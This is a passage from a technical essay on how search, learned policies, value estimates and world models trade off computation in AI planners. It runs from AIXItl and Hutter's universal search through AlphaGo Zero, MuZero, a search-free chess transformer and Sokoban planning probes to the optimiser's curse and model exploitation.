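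AIXI*tl* therefore searches through complete agents rather than through hypotheses about the environment. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action together with an estimate of the reward it expects to get. A candidate could be a brute-force planner, but it could also use learned rules or remember earlier calculations. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before acting, it generates every string of a chosen length $l_P$ and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own expected reward.
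2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs on the history. A program that takes longer than $t$ steps gets an estimate of zero.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

The proofs are necessary because a bad program could otherwise win every vote by reporting an enormous estimate. With them, AIXI*tl* does at least as well as every agent within the limits that has a short enough proof, measured by the reward each agent can justify expecting. An agent that cannot prove a good estimate gets no credit for acting well. Control may also pass from one program to another halfway through a strategy, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's chess game.

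Each cycle takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps. Setting $l$ to 100 bits allows about $10^{30}$ programs, none longer than about twelve characters of text. If each program needed only a nanosecond, one cycle would take 40 trillion years. The initial search through proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, which is larger still because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. A computer a thousand times faster would allow ten more bits, little more than one character of code.

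The running time of AIXI*tl* has no explicit factor of $b^h$, since a candidate program may plan more efficiently than by searching the whole tree. But AIXI*tl* finds that program by exhaustive search, so its running time grows exponentially with program length instead.

### The fastest algorithm for well-defined problems

Hutter also found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by $2^l$. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm that starts from any exact specification of a problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and looks for a faster program that provably gives the same answers. It runs three processes in parallel:

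- One process, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program $p$ solves the problem and that its running time on any input $x$ is at most $t_p(x)$.
- Another, also with 10%, calculates these time limits for the input at hand.
- The last, with 80%, runs the program that currently has the lowest time limit. It runs it for 1 step, then starts again and runs it for 2, then 4, then 8, and switches whenever a better program turns up.

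For every program $p$ with such a proof, the total time satisfies

$$\text{time}(x) \le 5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the limit $t_p(x)$, which is often short. Repeated restarts can make the last process take four times as many steps as $t_p(x)$, and because it gets only 80% of the computer's time, the factor rises to five. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on the input.

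Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the standard method takes about $2n^3$ operations. A known method needs only about $n^{2.81}$, and an even faster one, needing about $n^2 \log n$, might exist. If it does and can be proved to work, Hutter's algorithm will be nearly as fast for large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered the method.

The matrices would have to be impossibly large because the constant $c_p$ is proportional to $2^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the required proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, it exceeds $10^{302}$ steps. Hutter called the bounds "tremendous" and presented the result partly as a warning against notation that hides constants. He pointed out that the algorithm can save its progress through the proofs, so a user who solves the same problem repeatedly has to run these steps only once, but even that is impossible.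 He hoped that better theorem provers could reduce the constants. Related universal searches have solved some real tasks, including the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with any number of disks.

Even without the constants, the theorem would not make planning fast. It guarantees a running time within a factor of five of the best provable method's, which is still exponential if that method takes exponential time. It also requires an exact specification, which an agent still learning how its environment works doesn't have.

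### Limits that no speed removes

Part of AIXI's difficulty is that it is uncomputable, which faster hardware cannot change. Logicians rank uncomputable problems by what a machine would need to solve them. An ordinary computer can approach the answers to limit-computable problems. Harder ones require a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop.

Leike used this ranking to separate planning from learning. If the environment is known, computable and never stops producing observations, a program can compute an action whose value is within any chosen margin ε of the best. If the agent has to learn the environment, as AIXI does, such an action is only limit-computable, so a program can make guesses that eventually settle on one. Leike's upper bound for finding AIXI's exactly optimal actions is one level higher, where a machine with a halting oracle could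 settle on them in the limit. Learning from a universal set of hypotheses therefore adds a difficulty that planning in a known world doesn't have. A faster computer produces guesses sooner, but it still can't determine when a guess is good enough. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

More computation also brings an agent closer only to the version of AIXI that shares its prior, the weights it gives to environments before it has any experience. The choice of universal machine determines these weights. For pure prediction, this choice changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

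The "dogmatic prior" shows why faster hardware alone does not rescue plan search. It can be built around any computable policy, however foolish. It puts 99% of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The other 1% goes to an ordinary mixture of environments. With rewards scaled to total at most 1, deviating is worth at most 0.01, so the agent follows the policy whenever it expects more than that from doing so. While it does, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so it never gets evidence against the penalty.

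In Leike's example, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that is right only one time in three, worse than guessing at random. Unlimited computation does not help, because the agent has calculated correctly that, given its prior, deviating isn't worth the risk.

No accepted definition of a natural universal machine exists to rule out such priors, although Leike agrees that the machines behind them should count as unnatural. He concludes that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to its prior. Unlimited computation is therefore enough for plan search only if the prior is reasonable. Leike also shows that a different exploration rule, Thompson sampling, can help. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again. Its expected performance approaches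 the best achievable from the situations it reaches, although exploration may already have led it into a trap.

### Calculators and scratchpads

AIXI is also a poor guide to what an agent should do when it lacks computing power. Wyeth (2025) argues in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the theory of AIXI cannot directly address bounded rationality, because an agent with unlimited computation never has to limit how much it thinks or use external aids such as calculators and scratchpads. He credits the point to Abram Demski, who calls it the scratchpad problem.

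A person who has to multiply two ten-digit numbers would pay something for a calculator, but AIXI would not, because it can already work out what a reliable calculator would display. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, AIXI can also easily decrypt a message encrypted with a public key, because the key already determines the answer and only computation is missing. AIXI's rule assigns a value to information about the world, but it doesn't need to assign one to the result of a calculation.

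Wyeth tried to design a version of AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoning program. He concluded that AIXI has too much computing power for this research to produce much of interest. He still thinks that studying approximations of AIXI may yield progress. There is good reason to expect this, since an approximation that cannot multiply could learn from experience that it gets more reward after using a calculator, as it learns any other fact about its environment. But that would be a finding about the approximation, so AIXI's lack of metareasoning is no evidence that a bounded planner can do without it.

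### What speed can buy

Five more steps can matter a lot if the reward is 23 steps away. But how many steps a speed-up adds depends on how many options the planner considers at each step. The table is for an exhaustive search with no chance events, and the figure of 1.5 options is an average over many steps.

| Options considered per step | Sequences over 20 steps | Time at a million per second | Steps added by a thousandfold speed-up |
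|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁴⁰ | more than 10²⁶ years | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years | 3 |
| 4 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 5 |
| 2 | 1 million | 1 second | 10 |
| 1.5 | 3,300 | 3 milliseconds | 17 |

If a planner can rule out two of its four actions at every step, it gains as much over 20 steps as it would from a computer a million times faster, and as much over 40 steps as from one a trillion times faster. Subgoals, which divide a long plan into short ones, can reduce the search in a similar way. Faster hardware also helps a selective planner more, because a thousandfold speed-up lets it search 17 steps further if it considers an average of 1.5 options per step, but only 5 steps further if it considers four. A planner that searches far ahead therefore has to do so mostly by examining fewer plans, and faster hardware multiplies the benefit.

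To save computation, the planner has to reject most plans without predicting their results, and it will sometimes reject good ones. If only one 20-step plan works and a filter keeps the right action 95% of the time at each step, the plan has only a 36% chance of surviving. If the filter is right 99% of the time, the chance is 82%. These probabilities are the same whether the filter comes from the designers, from training or from the planner's own reasoning about what is worth considering.

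## Learned proposals, value estimates and subgoals

Planners that look far ahead on real hardware search selectively, mostly by using what they have learned. A learned policy can narrow the search by proposing a few promising actions at each step, and a learned value estimate can make it shallower by replacing the search beyond a certain step. A subgoal divides one long search into several short ones.

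Any of these would make planning practical in the example with four actions and 20 steps, where exhaustive search took almost 13 days at a million sequences per second.

- If a policy rules out two of the four actions at every step, the search takes one second.
- If a value estimate can judge the situation after ten steps, the planner has to go through only $4^{10}$ sequences, which is about a million and also takes one second.
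- If the planner knows a situation that a good plan passes through after ten steps, it can search for a way there and then for a way from there to the goal. These are two searches of about a million sequences each, and they take about two seconds in all.

The savings multiply, so a planner with both the policy and the value estimate has $2^{10}$ = 1,024 sequences to try, which takes about a millisecond.

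Perfect learning would replace search. A planner with a perfect value estimate would only have to predict the result of each action and choose the one whose result has the highest value, and a planner with a perfect policy would not have to predict anything. Real policies and value estimates contain errors, and search can correct some of them.

### Subgoals and multi-step actions

Finding the right subgoal can take most of the computation. Suppose the planner has 1,000 candidates for the halfway point and cannot tell which one is right. A single ten-step search shows how to reach them, but the planner then needs a separate search from each candidate to the goal. This takes about 17 minutes, still far less than the 13 days needed for a full twenty-step search. If the planner knows which situations it should reach after steps 5, 10 and 15, it needs only four searches of 1,024 sequences each,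 which take about four milliseconds in total.

Bidirectional search finds a halfway point without knowing it in advance. It works forward from the present situation and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. If each situation has about four possible predecessors, the planner again examines about two million sequences. But it needs an exact description of the goal and a model that it can run backward. The method therefore suits a puzzle with a known solved position better than a task such as earning as much reward as possible.

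A multi-step action is a fixed routine that the planner treats as one choice, such as walking to the door. With four routines of five steps each, a 20-step plan takes four choices, so there are only 256 plans. But four single actions can form 1,024 five-step sequences, and the routines cover only four of them, so the best plan may be missing. Keeping the single actions as options would restore it, but an exhaustive search would then have to check more plans than it would without the routines, so the planner saves time only if it tries the routines first.

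Subgoals can also exclude the best plan. Two short searches find the best route through the halfway point, but a better route may not go through it.

### How AlphaGo Zero trains on its own searches

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that DeepMind presented in 2017, gets its policy and its value estimate from a single neural network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the network improves by playing against itself. For a board position $s$, it outputs a probability $p$ for every move and an estimate $v$ of how likely the player to move is to win. It starts with random settings, and the program has no human games to learn from, only the rules. Training repeats the following steps:

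1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. As in MC-AIXI, each simulation follows the move with the highest sum of average value and exploration bonus. Here the bonus is proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the network's probability for the move and $N$ is the number of visits it has had.
2. **Evaluation.** When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. This replaces the random rollouts that MC-AIXI uses.
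3. **Play.** The program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities $\pi$ and picks its move from them.
4. **Imitation.** When the game is over, training adjusts the network so that $p$ moves closer to $\pi$, and $v$ moves closer to the result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The new network then guides the next searches.

The quantity that training reduces is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

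The first term is the error in the value estimate. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal the search's. The last discourages large values of the network's parameters $\theta$.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search visits them 200, 1,200 and 200 times. If $\pi$ is proportional to the visits, it is 12.5%, 75% and 12.5%. The search rated the second move higher than the network did, so training raises the network's probability for that move. In similar positions later, the search will try such a move sooner and can use its simulations further down the tree.

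Unlike MC-AIXI, a search with this exploration bonus does not have to try every action once. If two moves have equal values but probabilities of 0.4 and 0.004, the first gets about 99 visits before the second gets any. This helps in Go, where a player may have more than 300 legal moves, but the search may never try a good move to which the network gives a very low probability.

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and tested it with and without search. They measured its strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The full program, searching for five seconds per move, was rated 5,185, while the network alone, always playing its most probable move, was rated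 3,055.

With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would almost never beat the full program. But using a single pass and no search, it was nearly as strong as the first published AlphaGo, which had a rating of 3,144 and had beaten the European champion two years earlier, in 2015, using tree search on 176 graphics processors.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) described as its own teacher, uses its own planning to become a better planner. Its engineers designed the loop that does this, and neither AlphaGo Zero nor AlphaGo has a model of itself. Learned guidance greatly improved its planning without reflectivity, although only in one game with exact rules.

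### Planning with a learned model

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, extends the method to tasks whose rules the agent doesn't know. It learns a predictive model along with its policy and value estimate. The model only has to predict future rewards, values and move probabilities, not what the agent will see. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits MuZero with showing how closely planning and learning can work together, since search supplies better training targets and training improves later searches. It also traces MuZero's influence on later methods for handling chance events, complicated sets of actions and learning from recorded data.

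In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed search from different parts of MuZero to find out where it helps. They ran each version ten times on each of eight tasks, including two Atari games, three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0% and the full program got 100%.

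| Where MuZero used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both during training, but not in the final test | 90.3% |
| During training and in the final test | 100% |

Tree search during training accounts for 43.6 points of the 53.3-point difference between the first version and the last, and search during the final test accounts for the other 9.7. In most tasks, the agent could therefore have stopped searching after training with little loss in performance. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging a simulated two-part pendulum upright.

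Deep search also mattered less than one might expect. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training still learned reasonably strong policies, even for Go and Sokoban. Running more simulations during training helped up to a point, but too many hurt performance in several tasks. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, more than the agents had used in training, the median score fell by 4.7 points. The researchers suspected that errors in the learned model add up over long simulations. Replacing that model with the real simulator raised the median score by only about two points.

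Removing the policy from the search hurt performance much more. Hamrick and colleagues tried breadth-first search, which looks at all the actions at one level before going deeper and does not use the policy. They gave it the real simulator, so any errors had to come from the value estimate, and performance still collapsed. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each action once and take the one with the highest estimated value, but this worked much worse than following the policy without search. They attribute this to the value estimate being least accurate in situations that the policy rarely leads to, because the agent has little experience of them. A policy therefore reduces the computation needed and keeps the search in situations where the value estimate is reliable.

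These tasks were mostly deterministic and fully observable, and each agent learned only one. Hamrick and colleagues warned that popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning, so planning may matter more elsewhere.

### Exchanging search for training

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. Jones used AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, and the game of Hex, in which two players place stones and try to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had snapshots play 1,024 games against one another. On the 9×9 board, he also varied the search size from 1 to 512 positions.

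For every tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search compute. This trade-off ends once the search is down to a single position. Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less computation during play than during training. On reflection, he thought the difference was that a search needs to find a good move for only one position, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

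Whether extra training or extra search uses less total compute depends on how often the agent will play. Let $T$ be the compute used for training and $M$ the compute used for all the searches the agent will ever run. Ten times as much training with a fifteenth of the search uses $10T + M/15$, which is less than $T + M$ if $M$ is more than about 9.6 times $T$. More training therefore suits an agent that faces millions of similar decisions, while an agent that faces a new kind of problem only once should rely on search.

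In Jones's experiments, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until play was perfect. Each additional row and column of the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Learned guidance reduced the compute needed for search, but the compute needed to learn that guidance still grew exponentially with board size.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in agents trained to play Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises the combined results: strength in Elo points grows with the logarithm of training compute, and the best network size for a given amount of compute is predictable. If the same law held for Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger with the same training time by using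 networks up to 100 times as large. Neumann and Gros did not test this, and they pointed out that a smaller network has an advantage when time per move is limited, because each evaluation takes less time.

### Grandmaster chess without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to train a network to replace a chess engine's search. The group included Joel Veness, the lead author of the MC-AIXI paper. They took ten million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move and produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one processor 8,864 days. The group then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates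 from the position and the move. To play, the network rates each legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorisation cannot explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2,299. The gap may exist because humans resigned in lost positions where programs kept playing, because the two groups' ratings are not comparable, or because programs were better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

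Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among chess programs. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it, played both with and without search. They ran 400 simulations per move when searching, and otherwise used their value networks to compare the positions after each legal move.

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
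| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2,299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | not tested | 2,711 |

Search added 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. The transformer was 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. Larger networks played better, but Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether still larger ones would close the gap. The programs were trained differently and received different information, so comparisons between them are rough.

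The network had particular trouble finishing games it had almost won. When several moves all had an estimated chance of winning close to 100%, it could play a move towards one win, then a move towards another, and make no progress, because it had no memory of its previous moves and no plan to follow. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them were rated above 99%, so the agent that played on Lichess had some help from search.

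### Networks that learned to plan in Sokoban

A network without a search procedure in its code may still look ahead internally. Researchers have studied this most closely in Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a network for such tasks called DRC. It has no separate predictive model or built-in planner and learns only from rewards. But it keeps an internal state from one move to the next and updates that state several times before each move.

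In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a small recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters. They made the agent stand still at the start of each level while the network kept computing. With six of these thinking steps, it solved an additional 4.7% of the levels. Adding more steps, up to 16, did not help further and slightly reduced performance. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where pushing the first box onto a target too early blocks the rest of the solution. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network without memory between moves did much worse, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

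The agent also gained time by itself, sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box. It did this mostly in the first five moves, even though it lost 0.1 points with every move. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. This suggests that the network had learned during training to delay its moves when more computation would help.

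Taufeeque and colleagues and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to find out what the network computes during this time. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a specific fact from a network's internal activity. For every square of the board, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Another predicted the agent's future movements. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's activity than when given only the picture of the board, so the network had already computed something about its future moves.

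Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board and watched them change as the network computed. Several connected routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, as in a bidirectional search. When an obvious route turned out to be blocked, the arrows changed to a longer one. The predictions became more accurate over 15 extra rounds of computation before the first move.

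A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, so both groups also changed the network's activity. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added patterns representing the long route to the activity. Doing this in the final layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. With patterns from untrained probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The arrows usually changed too, which indicates that the agent was following a different plan.

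Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, trying to change moves throughout ordinary levels. Intervening on the directions of boxes succeeded in 43.7% of cases, or 77.8% when any of the three alternative directions counted as a success. Many of the failures were pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, which the agent did not make. Intervening on the agent's own directions succeeded in only 7.1% of cases. The network seems to choose the boxes' routes first and then fit the agent's walking around them, much as a planner would use subgoals.

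The two groups disagree on whether this is search. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network forms plans, evaluates them and improves them. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it proven that the network has a plan controlling its moves, but they found no sign that it holds several complete plans at once or stores a value for each. They think its behaviour strongly suggests search, but they could not rule out a complicated set of learned rules. Plan search requires comparing many plans, but the probes have mostly shown one plan improving over time, and only occasionally alternatives to it.

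Pacing is a basic form of metareasoning, because the agent computes for longer before it acts, but it doesn't seem to depend on a self-model. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the agent was walking in a circle, but the probe did only slightly better than always answering yes. A simple probe could miss a more complicated representation, but the network may well have learned when to delay without representing that it is delaying.

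### Habit and stored search

In the December 2023 LessWrong post *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?*, the pseudonymous writer faul sname asked why AlphaGo needs a policy network, since the original version already had a value network to judge positions and simulations to predict the results of moves. The policy network only recognised which moves were normal in a position, yet a chart in the AlphaGo paper showed that the program was much stronger with it. This suggests that much of AlphaGo's strength comes from recognising normal moves, and that choosing moves purely by their predicted results works worse.

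The post also offers the less surprising explanation that the policy network saves computation. Rating every move with the value network could take 361 evaluations, one for each point on the board, whereas the policy network rates them all in one pass. One commenter guessed that AlphaGo would do better without its policy network if it had about 40 times as much computation for search, but cited no test of this. Another argued that a good policy network identifies moves worth examining, which aren't always the moves most likely to win. faul sname also suggested that the value network might slightly overrate some positions. Hamrick and colleagues' experiment supports this idea, since breadth-first search did badly even with a perfect simulator when the policy no longer kept it away from unfamiliar situations.

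In AlphaGo Zero, MuZero, and Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, most of what looks like habit is the stored result of earlier search. AlphaGo Zero's policy is trained to reproduce the results of its own searches, and the transformer learned from more than 24 years of Stockfish's computation. In MuZero, search contributed far more during training than in the final test. This fits Jones's finding that training can replace search at a steady rate.

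A network can learn useful habits without imitating a planner. The original AlphaGo's policy network first learned from human games, although the players had presumably thought ahead about many of those moves. The Sokoban network had no searches to imitate. Early in its training, the benefit of thinking steps grew quickly. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned rules of thumb that made the extra computation unnecessary there.

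The stored-search reading therefore explains AlphaGo Zero and the chess transformer better, but stored results help a general planner less than the strength of those systems suggests. They are useful only in situations similar to those the planner trained on, and elsewhere it has to search with less reliable guidance. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man, then putting them in new mazes with a perfect simulator. Search improved the agents' scores, especially for those that had seen few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes directly.

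## How a hard search exploits errors in the predictive model

More search can make a planner act worse if its predictive model has errors. A plan may get the best score because it is good or because the model overrates it. The more plans a search compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model badly overrates. This may be why MuZero's scores fell slightly when Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents extra simulations.

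### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a planner compares ten plans that are all truly worth 0, and each score contains a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is about 1.5 on average, so it overestimates that plan's value by about 1.5 even though no individual score is biased. The highest score averages about 2.5 with 100 such plans and about 3.2 with 1,000. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

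The figures follow from the distribution of the highest score. If $F(v)$ is the probability that one score is at most $v$, and the errors are independent, the probability that all $n$ scores are at most $v$ is $F(v)^n$. With $f$ as the density of a single score, the average highest score is

$$\int v \, n\,F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\, dv$$

It grows slowly. For the 1.1 trillion plans in the example with four actions and 20 steps, it would be only about 7.

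*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that covers plans with different true values. The plan the planner picks scores at least as high as the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher. Its error, defined as score minus true value, is therefore at least as large as the best plan's. If scores are unbiased, the best plan's error averages zero, so the picked plan's error averages zero or more.

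The curse weakens when plans differ clearly in value. For three plans worth the same, the planner overestimates its chosen plan by 0.85 on average. For three plans worth −1, 0 and 1, the average overestimate is 0.54, and the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found an error in their simulation. The curse also weakens when plans share errors. If two plans begin with the same ten steps, mistakes in predicting those steps apply to both and don't affect which plan looks better.

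*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that an inflated score doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. If all the scores are equally unreliable, the plan with the highest one is usually still the best choice. Decisions get worse when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose a planner correctly scores a familiar plan at 1. It also considers some unfamiliar plans that are truly worth 0, and its scores for them have the same random errors as before.

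| Unfamiliar plans considered | Chance that one of them scores above 1 | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.18 |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Here the planner would do best if it never looked at the unfamiliar plans.

More computation corrects only some of these errors. Monte Carlo tree search gives extra samples to actions that look promising, so the estimated value of an action that looked good by luck soon drops. But all the samples come from the same model, so if it wrongly predicts that a wall has a gap, the extra simulations will go through the gap too.

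Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior estimate of what such plans are usually worth. If true values and errors both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the planner should halve every score. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, it should divide every score by 10. With the right prior, this correction removes the curse. AIXI's rule already works this way, because it averages over all its hypotheses before choosing an action. Several commenters on lukeprog's LessWrong essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* ask where an ordinary decision-maker would get the prior. The planner also has to know how unreliable each score is.

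### Errors that compound

Errors accumulate along a plan. A model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time predicts all of a ten-step plan correctly about 90% of the time, but all of a 100-step plan only about 37% of the time. To reach 90% over 100 steps, it would have to be 99.9% accurate at each step.

This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. In practice, some errors, such as a wrong prediction about the colour of a wall, do no harm. Others make later errors more likely, because the model then predicts from an imaginary situation unlike any in its training data.

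The 37% also applies to a plan chosen without looking at its score, and search makes the odds worse. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 plans reach the goal, and that the model correctly predicts success for 37 of them but wrongly predicts it for 1% of the other plans. The search then finds 37 good plans and 999 bad ones that look just as good. If it picks one of these at random, the plan fails about 96% of the time.

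An agent can limit the damage by planning again after every action, as MC-AIXI does. Each new search starts from what the agent has observed, so earlier prediction errors don't carry over. But if the reward is 100 steps away, the agent still has to choose its first action by comparing 100-step predictions.

### Shorter horizons for worse models

A planner with a less accurate model should look less far ahead, even if computation is free. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this using discount factors. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of a reward by a factor of γ for every step of delay, which gives a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The task has a true discount factor $\gamma_e$, but the planner may use a smaller one. If it has observed the result of each action in each state $n$ times,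 and knows the rewards, then with probability at least $1-p$ its loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_e - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_e)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{p}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the highest reward per step, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which falls to zero as γ approaches $\gamma_e$. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, which rises with γ and falls with more data. The best γ is therefore usually intermediate, and it increases as the model improves.

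$|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal when the rewards are known but how states change is not. With ten states and two actions, this number grows from one policy at γ = 0 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies as γ approaches 1. Shortening the horizon by lowering γ therefore works much like comparing fewer plans, because fewer bad policies can look best.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments of that size with a true discount factor of 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100 steps. The planner learned its model from between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions, then computed the exact best policy for that model. Even with the most data, the best γ for planning averaged at most about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. They also ran tree search with an accurate simulator on RockSample, a standard planning task. An intermediate search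 depth gave the most reward, and the best depth grew as they raised the number of simulations from 5,000 to 100,000. With few samples, sampling error affects the search much as a wrong model does. MC-AIXI's short horizons may therefore have reduced its performance less than they seem to have, given how little it had learned about its environments.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. If the policies can vary continuously, every model that distinguishes between them is exploitable unless its ranking exactly matches the real one. This remains true if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies.

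Many of these reversals could be too small to matter, so the paper also derives a safe horizon. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Up to the horizon

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

the model and reality cannot both prefer opposite policies by more than ε. With an error of 1% and ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends it to 101 steps, so a model has to be 100 times as accurate to allow a horizon about nine times as long. These are worst-case figures, and in many tasks a planner could safely look further ahead.

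### Planners that exploit learned models

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found a clear case of exploitation in a simulated robot arm picking up a cube and moving it to a target. Their planner, RP1, repeatedly revises a 25-step plan using a predictive model trained beforehand on camera images. The model predicted that the cube would attach to the gripper even when the grasp missed, and the planner exploited this error. One round of retraining on the planner's failures raised success on hard tasks from 83.4% to 88.6% in one setting and from 66.6% to 84.8% in another.

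Exploitation does not always cause much trouble. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences between predicted and actual rewards on the pendulum task Acrobot, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. The differences were probably small because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. The paper notes that its models may be less accurate in other environments.

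### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to collect data on the plans that the search chooses, and the cube experiment shows that this can work. But the agent has to carry out bad plans to learn that they are bad, which may be expensive or dangerous outside a simulator. The improved model also changes which plans look best, so the next search may find different errors.

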